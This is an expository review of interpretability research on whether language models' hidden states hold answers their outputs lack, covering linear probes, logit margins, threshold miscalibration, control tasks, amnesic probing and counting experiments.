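Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. Each model answered about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the greedy one. They also added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model judged which answers were right, and its accuracy was above 99%, based on a human check of 1,080 of its verdicts.

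The researchers tried three external scores. The first was the probability of the whole answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the reply that meant "correct". The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden states for a question and answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, because otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can't answer instead of wrong answers.

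The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four question types. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often recognise a right answer they were unlikely to generate.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

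For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, and the researchers added the right answer by hand. The probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. That share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

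Chance can't explain this result, since wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. But the added answer came from a database, while the others came from the model, which may have invented some of the names. The wrong answers in the probe's training data also came from sampling at a high temperature, which can produce odd names. A probe that had learned to tell real names from invented ones would favour the added answer even if it had no information about who married whom. One could test this explanation by adding some other person's spouse to the list and checking how often the probe ranks that name first.

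Choosing answers with the probe improved accuracy modestly. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions on average. Picking the most probable of the sampled answers gave 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. That last figure would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied what looks like an extreme case of hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, 1,200 logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions are valid. The others differ from a valid one by a single change, such as a negation or a swap of two nouns. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

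A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The problems use 30 proof structures, each in 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data. The AUC was still 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones. A probe reached 0.817 without the premises, so some of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded by itself. With the premises it reached 0.962, so the model had also related the conclusion to them.

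Villuri and colleagues also measured the model's logit margin m (YES minus NO), which requires no probe or training. It ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe could read had therefore reached the model's output scores and was lost when those scores were turned into a word. This weakens the impression from the earlier results that the model knows the answer and conceals it.

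Greedy decoding prints YES whenever the margin m is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, m was positive for all 1,200 problems, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose the margins are 3.8 and 3.2 for two valid conclusions, and 2.7 and 2.1 for two invalid ones. Both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. With a threshold of 2.93 instead of 0, it would get all four right.

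The researchers fitted such a threshold, a single number, on 29 of the proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

### Worked examples move the threshold

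With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic problems rose to 81.9%, almost the same as with the fitted threshold. The AUC of the margin hardly changed (0.880 without examples and 0.893 with them, on the problems used for this comparison), which suggests that the examples taught the model little about logic. They mostly re-centred the margins, lowering the average from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The order of the margins stayed largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two conditions.

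Letting the model write a reasoning trace raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation, as it can in recall.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether the threshold matters more generally by varying the phrasing, answer labels and order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did. So when rewording a question changes a model's accuracy, the model's ability to tell right from wrong may stay nearly the same.

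The table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the 1,200 problems.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the printed answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model for a different reason. In 113 cases, its reply contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were well placed, so reading the answers from them avoided this problem.

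The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest, though it is still statistically significant. Even these differences may be slightly too large as estimates of what the output lacks, because the probe learned from labelled problems and the margin did not. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 problems (about 63%) that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must have been wrong on about 30 problems that the model got right. The net gain was only about 22 problems in 1,200.

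Villuri and colleagues also examined whether preference training, in which developers reward answers that people like, had taught the model to say YES. Before any such training, the 0.6B model already had a large offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4B model had almost none. So the offset looks more like a weakness of small models than an effect of training them to please users.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

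When a model's printed answers are no better than chance, the logit margin and the probe together can distinguish three situations.

| Situation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could repair the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Using the hidden states |
| Undetected | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

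Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. For comparison, the researchers gave it problems in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions were the right ones for other problems, so a position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no information to recover. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap is larger than the one on the logic problems and is the best sign of concealment in the study, although the concealed information was weak.

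"Undetected" means only that a linear probe found nothing. A more powerful probe might succeed, and the model might work out the answer if it wrote a reasoning trace. The three situations also don't cover every failure. When the researchers asked for the letters "B" and "A" instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The model had evidently separated valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters, an error that moving the threshold can't fix.

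The difference between ranking and calibration also matters when models state their confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts events and attaches a probability to each prediction. A probe separated right from wrong predictions about as well as the stated probabilities did (AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758, respectively), but its probabilities were better calibrated. They stayed close to the true frequencies, while the model was right only 70% of the time when it gave a probability of about 93%.

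Probes need calibration too. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked medical statements well, but for one model the best cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of language. The result of comparing a probe with a model's printed answers therefore depends on whether both had a well-chosen threshold.

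### What a probe has to beat

In the logic problems, the model could only answer YES or NO, so the wording of its answer gave no clue to whether it was correct. Most claims about hidden knowledge come from tasks in which models write freely, so Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

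When keywords in the answer determined correctness, the simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the classifier's lead in the 4B model grew to between 12 and 13 points, for example 0.947 against 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the visible features didn't help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, and these failures were visible in the text. The probe's success was therefore not evidence that the hidden states contained more than the text, though these results don't prove that they didn't.

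The choice of output baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers along that direction. On multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, this method did up to 32 percentage points better than choosing the answer whose text had the highest probability. That baseline scores each answer separately. The paper's revised abstract from October 2026, under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, adds a comparison with models that answer by letter. Outside TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the best letter-based output did better than the hidden-state direction.

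Labels can also create a gap between internal states and output. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models recognise three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by booking a flight. Linear probes on four models got all three properties right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 requests. When asked to classify the same requests, with four worked examples in the prompt, the models got only 54–69% right.

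The probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, though, while the prompt contained only four. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests, using only word counts from the text, got 83–86%. They also did much better than the models' own answers, so a probe's higher accuracy is not by itself evidence of hidden knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gap was on whether a request needs outside information, where the probe was right 97% of the time and the model 79%. On whether a request changes something, the figures were 99% and 98%. What counts as outside information depends partly on the researchers' definitions, and 1,600 examples convey a definition better than four do.

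Choo and colleagues acknowledge this difference in access. They also found evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the wording does. On 220 requests with misleading phrases, such as a request that mentions a "current stock" report but already gives the number from it, the probes got 58–62% right and the text classifiers got 36–39% right.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much hidden states add to a good baseline. The researchers trained an error detector on the prompt, the answer, the token scores and the agreement among repeated answers, then added the score from a probe of the hidden states. They used cybersecurity questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the models had to produce the identifiers of known attacks and software weaknesses, the probe raised the AUC by at most about 0.004. The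 identifier alone already gave 0.983 for one model, so there was little left to improve. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and the larger gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found gains of about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper suggests this is because an answer's correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it. The hidden states must, however, contain the decision to refuse a question, since the model makes that decision itself.

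Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used probes to predict how poorly a model does on each next token, rather than whether its answer is correct. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's correlation with the error. A clear signal remained in some models and almost none in others. Where it remained, a probe that flagged 20% of the answers caught about one in eight of the question-answering errors that confidence missed.

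### Does the threshold explain hidden knowledge?

The main finding of Villuri and colleagues is that a constant offset hides the answer, so a misplaced threshold can make a model look ignorant. This can't explain the earlier gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers to one question. If all their scores are 3 points too high, the order and K stay the same. In effect, K already gives P(True) the benefit that Qwen3-0.6B got from the fitted threshold. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap either.

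The case is different when the offset varies from answer to answer. The probability of an answer depends partly on its length and on how common its words are, which is why "The city of Rome" did so badly in the invented example. Length should affect P(True) less, but a model may still be more likely to approve a famous name than an obscure one. Researchers could try to measure such preferences by asking the model to judge each answer without the question, and then subtract them. This correction might raise the external K, but when Villuri and colleagues estimated the offset in their own task from prompts without real content, accuracy reached only 55.9%.

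The more serious problem is that the internal score was trained and the external scores were not. The probe learned from 4,000 labelled answers, while P(True) relied on a single prompt that the researchers had not optimised. Their definition requires an internal score to beat *every* external score, but they tested only three. Using labels to stretch or shift a single external score would not help, because the answers would stay in the same order. But labels could train a classifier to combine the three scores and other features, such as answer length. If the probe still had a higher K than a classifier trained on the same 4,000 answers, the difference would have to come from the hidden states, not the labels.

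*Inside-Out* doesn't include this comparison, so it shows only that a trained probe can rank answers better than three untrained output scores can. I expect a trained output score would narrow the gap, especially in Llama, where the gap was only 14%.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) compared language models' written answers about statistics with estimates from a linear model trained on their hidden states. With a few dozen labelled examples, the linear model was often more accurate, especially for less common statistics, and this held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. After training on other statistics, it could also be more accurate than the written answers on a statistic for which it had no labels. The linear model still had training that the text output lacked, but it can't have learned that statistic's values from the labels.

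Comparisons between responses to the same question also provide some evidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that runs its layers repeatedly, and tried to predict from the first 48 tokens of a response whether the eventual answer would be right. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe of the hidden states had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that used the words. A language model trained to read the same text did about as well as the probe when comparing responses across different questions. But the hidden states still had some predictive value when comparing two responses to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't help predict which one is right.

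The dispute doesn't affect the behavioural tests of recall, which compare a model's outputs in different contexts and use no probes. But it changes what "the output lacks the answer" should mean. In Qwen3-0.6B, the logits mostly contained the answer that the printed text lacked, so this knowledge would seem hidden to a user who sees only the text but not to a developer with access to the logits.

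### Signals that only a model's own states contain

If a model has private information about whether it can answer a question, its own hidden states should predict its success better than another model's do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers ran a question through a model, took the hidden states before it answered, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained a second probe to predict the same model's success from a different model's hidden states.

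On the full sets of questions, the model's own states had no consistent advantage over the other model's states. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe of Gemma's states that predicts Gemma's success can also predict Llama's fairly well. To remove this shortcut, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the models got right.

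On these disputed questions, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the possible improvement:

gap closed = (own AUC − other AUC) / (1 − other AUC)

For example, an increase from 0.500 to 0.525 closes 5% of the gap. When a version of the test included a larger model among the competitors, the three original models had AUC gains of 0.015 to 0.034. There was no advantage in mathematics. This difference makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem is much the same for all of them. In factual tasks, the advantage also appeared only after the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recall.

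The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because disputed questions put the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's states indicate that Gemma will succeed, the probe tends to predict that Llama will too, which is always wrong on a disputed question. Part of the advantage may therefore come from misleading information in the other model's states. But even this explanation requires Gemma's states to contain information about Gemma's own success, so the finding is still evidence for private information about recall. It doesn't show that a model's hidden states contain the right answer when the model fails.

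A probe can also detect an error in a model's calculation without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step calculations. Probes recognised the altered calculations with an AUC above 0.98 in all five setups, but they were close to chance at predicting wrong final answers.

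Whether a probe can detect a factual error seems to depend on how the error arises. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that some false answers have distinctive hidden states, which makes them easy to detect. Other false answers draw on knowledge that the model associates with the subject, and their hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model has recalled information, not whether that information is true. For example, if a model is asked for the bassist of the band Love and Money and recalls the wrong member, a probe may have little to distinguish that answer from the correct one, Bobby Paterson.

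## If an answer can be decoded, does the model use it?

A language model's hidden states contain information that can't affect its next token. After the last layer, a probe may still be able to read from the hidden state at "Colosseum" that the landmark is in Italy. But the model computes the next token only from the state at the final position, and no layers remain to carry information there from "Colosseum". Researchers could replace the state at "Colosseum" with random numbers and the model would output the same token.

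In most other places, neither the architecture nor a probe can settle whether the model uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that probing "should be used only to generate hypotheses" about which parts of a network matter for a concept, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

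### What a good probe score leaves open

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can learn its task from the labels instead of reading the answer from the model. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get such tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

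selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo labelled real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and arbitrary tags with 71.2%, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. Because the more powerful probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it labelled real parts of speech, its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

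*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language, because it always gives a word the same random tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that it is unclear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences. It also points out that a probe's score, with any control task, doesn't show whether the model uses the same information in its own predictions, because researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task.

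A model may well not use information that can be decoded from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. A probe still read tense from a network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the word vectors started out random, a probe of the same kind of network reached only 61.4%, where chance is 50%. These networks were not transformers, but a transformer's layers only add to the residual stream, so information that came in with the words can easily stay there whether or not the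 model uses it.

### Removing what the probe reads

If a model uses a property, taking the property out of its hidden states should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a transformer that learned language by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and went on until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. If W holds a probe's weights, each deletion is

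h_new = h − W⁺W h

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Multiplying h_new by W gives zero, so that probe can no longer read anything. The researchers then let BERT predict words from the reduced states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The table gives the results in percent for four of the six properties. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The task was easy because the words were visible in the input.

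| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could decode fairly well where phrases start, yet deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Parts of speech did matter, since deleting them harmed the predictions far more than the random deletion did. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and losing that many ruins the predictions whichever ones they are.

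Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, although six properties are too few to establish that. They also made the deletions after BERT's last layer, so earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random deletion did.

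A deletion can also remove the wrong feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on hidden states built to lack a concept altogether. The probe still scored above chance when the concept was correlated with a feature the states did contain, and its accuracy rose with that correlation. Deleting what such a probe reads would delete the other feature, and if the model then did worse, researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been using the concept.

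Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a finer version of the test to Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a second network to split its hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a published probe for truth, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would shift the logit margin between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small share.

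Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of the statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random sets changed 1%. Some of this difference arose because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true, so the shared features influence the answer, but removing them doesn't make the model truthful.

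Models can differ in how much they use the information a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models tested, but changing the decoded directions in Qwen3 14B only weakly affected the words it predicted.

### Ten apples

Counting is a good test case because the right answer is a single number and models get it wrong in regular ways. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count up to ten shapes. The model cuts an image into patches and gives its answer from one extra token. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total from a single patch's state with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that state with one from an image with a different total didn't change the answer. This partly follows from the design,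 as with the Colosseum, because at the very end the patches can no longer affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet the same kind of replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The design doesn't explain this result, which shows that a weak probe result doesn't prove a state is unimportant.

In language models, the best-known claim of this kind is that the right count is present and a late layer destroys it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appears. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and 7B correctly answered 10. With greedy decoding, each model gave the same answer in all ten repetitions.

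Venkatesh then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of words n from the hidden state at the final position, and graded it by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of n from its average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on. The lists had 3 to 15 words, so an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.4 words, and rounding the probe's prediction would usually give the right count. R² was still 0.997 at layer 14, where, according to the logit lens, the model settles on 8.

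In the lens readings, the top number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it, which suggests that this MLP caused the error. A late MLP also wrote the final wrong number in the other two failing models. Across the three models, this happened at 85–93% of the network's depth. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that the MLP overwrites it.

But the number that the MLP replaced in Llama-3.2-1B, 12, was also wrong. The lens showed 12 before this MLP for every tested list from 8 to 15 words. However, the lens shows only the top number, and the rest of the state evidently varies with the length of the list, since the probe decodes the length from those same layers. So Venkatesh can't be quite right to take the constant 12 as evidence that the MLP receives the same input whatever the length. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number before the decisive MLP at first rises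 with the length of the list (6 for seven words, 8 for nine, 10 for ten), then stays at 10 for eleven and twelve words.

If the MLP in layer 14 overwrites a correct count, removing it should bring that count back. Venkatesh set its output to zero:

| Words in the list | Normal answer | Answer without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
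| 15 | 8 | 16 |

The ablation never produced a correct answer. It replaced one wrong answer with another for the two longest lists, made the only correct answer wrong, and left the answer for the ten-word list at 8. Other components must also be pushing the answer towards 8, as Venkatesh accepts.

The larger Llama model gives the claim more support. When Venkatesh replaced the output of its layer-26 MLP with that MLP's average output on lists of different words, the model's answers for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words were 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three are right and the others are off by one. Before the replacement, the model had answered 14 for eleven words. Setting the output to zero worked much less well, and the model still answered 14 for ten words. Separating the ten words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces made the model answer 10, and the same MLP then favoured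 10 over 14. But when Venkatesh kept the spaces and reworded the question to begin with "how many", the model answered 10 even though the MLP still favoured 14. So this MLP contributes to the error but is not its only cause.

### A count or a position?

The probe results have a more basic weakness, because a probe can predict the count perfectly by reading position. In a list of identical words, the count equals the length of the list, and each extra word moves the end of the prompt one position further along. Transformers have to track position for many other reasons, and they can do so without counting anything.

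The pattern across layers fits this explanation. R² was −0.17 at the embedding, where the final token's vector is the same in every prompt, and above 0.99 one layer later. That is very early for a model to have understood the question and counted the apples. Probes also did well on lists of different words, where the number of words is again the length of the list. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that counted ten apples correctly, still answered 10 when Venkatesh replaced one "apple" with "banana". It answered 0 for a list of bananas, so it can't have relied on length alone, but length may have contributed a lot.

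Measuring the length is a good way to count identical words. But in that case, the hidden states contain information from which the answer can be computed, and the probe learns from its labels how to turn that information into a number. We don't know whether the model itself ever made that conversion.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that would help. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a reasoning trace will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in the trace. To control for position, the researchers trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The original probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so their predictions relied on more than position. This control wouldn't work on Venkatesh's lists,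 because all states at the same position have the same count. It requires lists in which the count and the length vary separately.

### Letters in a word

Counting the letter *p* in "apple" avoids the worst of this problem, since words of equal length can contain different numbers of *p*'s. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters such questions. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The models without instruction training were right about a third of the time, as they would be by guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models split their answers almost evenly among the three numbers.

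Probes did much better, decoding the number of a given letter with over 80% accuracy in most layers at the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two tokens.

Datta and colleagues left out control tasks because no word appeared in both the training and the test data, which rules out memorising words. But the probe could still use word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter. It could also be computing the count itself rather than reading one that the model made. If the hidden state contains the spelling of "apple", a probe trained on thousands of labelled words can learn to add up the *p*'s. One way to check would be to probe for a letter that the question doesn't mention. If the number of *l*'s were equally decodable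 when the question is about *p*, the model would not have computed the count in response to the question.

To find out where the right answer gets lost, the researchers applied the logit lens and tracked

gap = P(printed answer) − P(right answer)

using only questions that the model got wrong. The gap grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its MLP about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP added about 7.5. Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer.

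The measure doesn't justify so strong a word, because the gap can grow even while the right answer becomes more probable. For example, a middle layer might give the printed answer a probability of 0.02 and the right one 0.01, because the model doesn't yet give much probability to any number. If the last layer gives them 0.50 and 0.30, the gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.20, though the right answer is thirty times as probable as before. The researchers also selected cases where the model answered wrongly, so the printed answer had to be more probable than the right one at the last layer. A model that almost always answers 1 may also just have a constant offset toward 1 in its logits, as Qwen3-0.6B had toward YES when it answered YES to everything.

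Patching gives some causal support. Patching one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer with states from a question that has the desired answer lowered the model's preference for that answer. But Datta and colleagues didn't test whether removing the suspected components makes the model count correctly, and they acknowledge that their methods may not give a complete causal account.

### How far 205 models can count

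Small models might be bad at this. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models, including recent commercial ones. They showed each model a sequence such as "a,a,a,a", asked for the number of items, and gradually made the sequence longer. A model's *counting capacity* is the greatest length at which it usually gives the exact count. To estimate it, they assumed that each model has one success rate above 50% up to that length and another below 50% beyond it, then chose the length that made the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

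Every model whose limit could be determined lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 and Claude Fable 5 to 317. Accuracy typically drops abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the limit. The limit also depends on how the items look. One leading model could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

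Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. To test whether the model dropped the hundred while writing out a long number, Dai and Fan had it answer in English words, and then in digits separated by spaces. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. The final answer was therefore probably wrong before the model began to write it, though the error could have occurred in the model's reasoning trace.

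Reasoning traces help with recall and multi-step calculations, but the median change in counting capacity was zero across 77 models that Dai and Fan could run with reasoning on and off. The median number of generated tokens rose 224-fold. Individual models differed widely. Among the open-weight models, one more than doubled its capacity and another lost 40%.

Dai and Fan attribute this to whether a model's notes can refer to a specific place in the text. A model tracking which object is in which place can write down the state after each swap and find its place in the text again. But if a model counting a row of identical letters writes "37 so far", nothing shows which letter was the 37th. Their object-tracking results fit this explanation, since reasoning improved tracking in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. A model could in principle copy out the sequence and number each item,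 but the two models they asked to copy a sequence also began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

### Changing the count inside the model

Dai and Fan also examined the hidden states of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, always with reasoning off. Linear probes at four depths predicted the count with an R² of 0.94 to 0.999 on counts they hadn't been trained on. Because the counts span a wide range, a probe can have a high R² and still miss the exact number. For counts from 1 to 50, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 1.4 items. In the range where the models count reliably, the best probe predictions, once rounded, matched the true count 69–96% of the time.

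Past a model's limit, the probes' readout matched the true count at most 11% of the time, less often than the model's own answers did. In the early layers, the readout still rose with the true count, but more slowly than it did below the limit. At the last layer, it fell as the true count rose. These results don't fit the idea that the model holds a perfect count but fails to output it. However, the probes were trained only on shorter sequences, so they may be responsible for some of the errors.

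The researchers then changed the decodable count at the final token. If a probe reads n̂ = w · h + b, the simplest edit that makes it read a target number t is

h_new = h + (t − n̂) · w / (w · w)

The answer stayed the same in almost all of about 1,500 runs with edits of this general kind. For example, a probe would read 30 instead of 20 after the edit, but the model would still answer 20. So at the final token, the models weren't using the direction the probe had found.

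Patching in the whole final-layer state from a prompt with a different count made each model output the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials. This was expected, since that state alone determines the logits. More informatively, the transfer still worked when the researchers reset the decodable count to its old value, and it never worked when they transferred only the decodable count. The transfer began to work only in late layers, such as layer 68 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In that model, it began at the same layer when the task was to copy a number from the prompt. In the other models, the starting layers for the two tasks were usually a few layers apart. The late layers therefore seem to encode numbers for output in general, not only counts.

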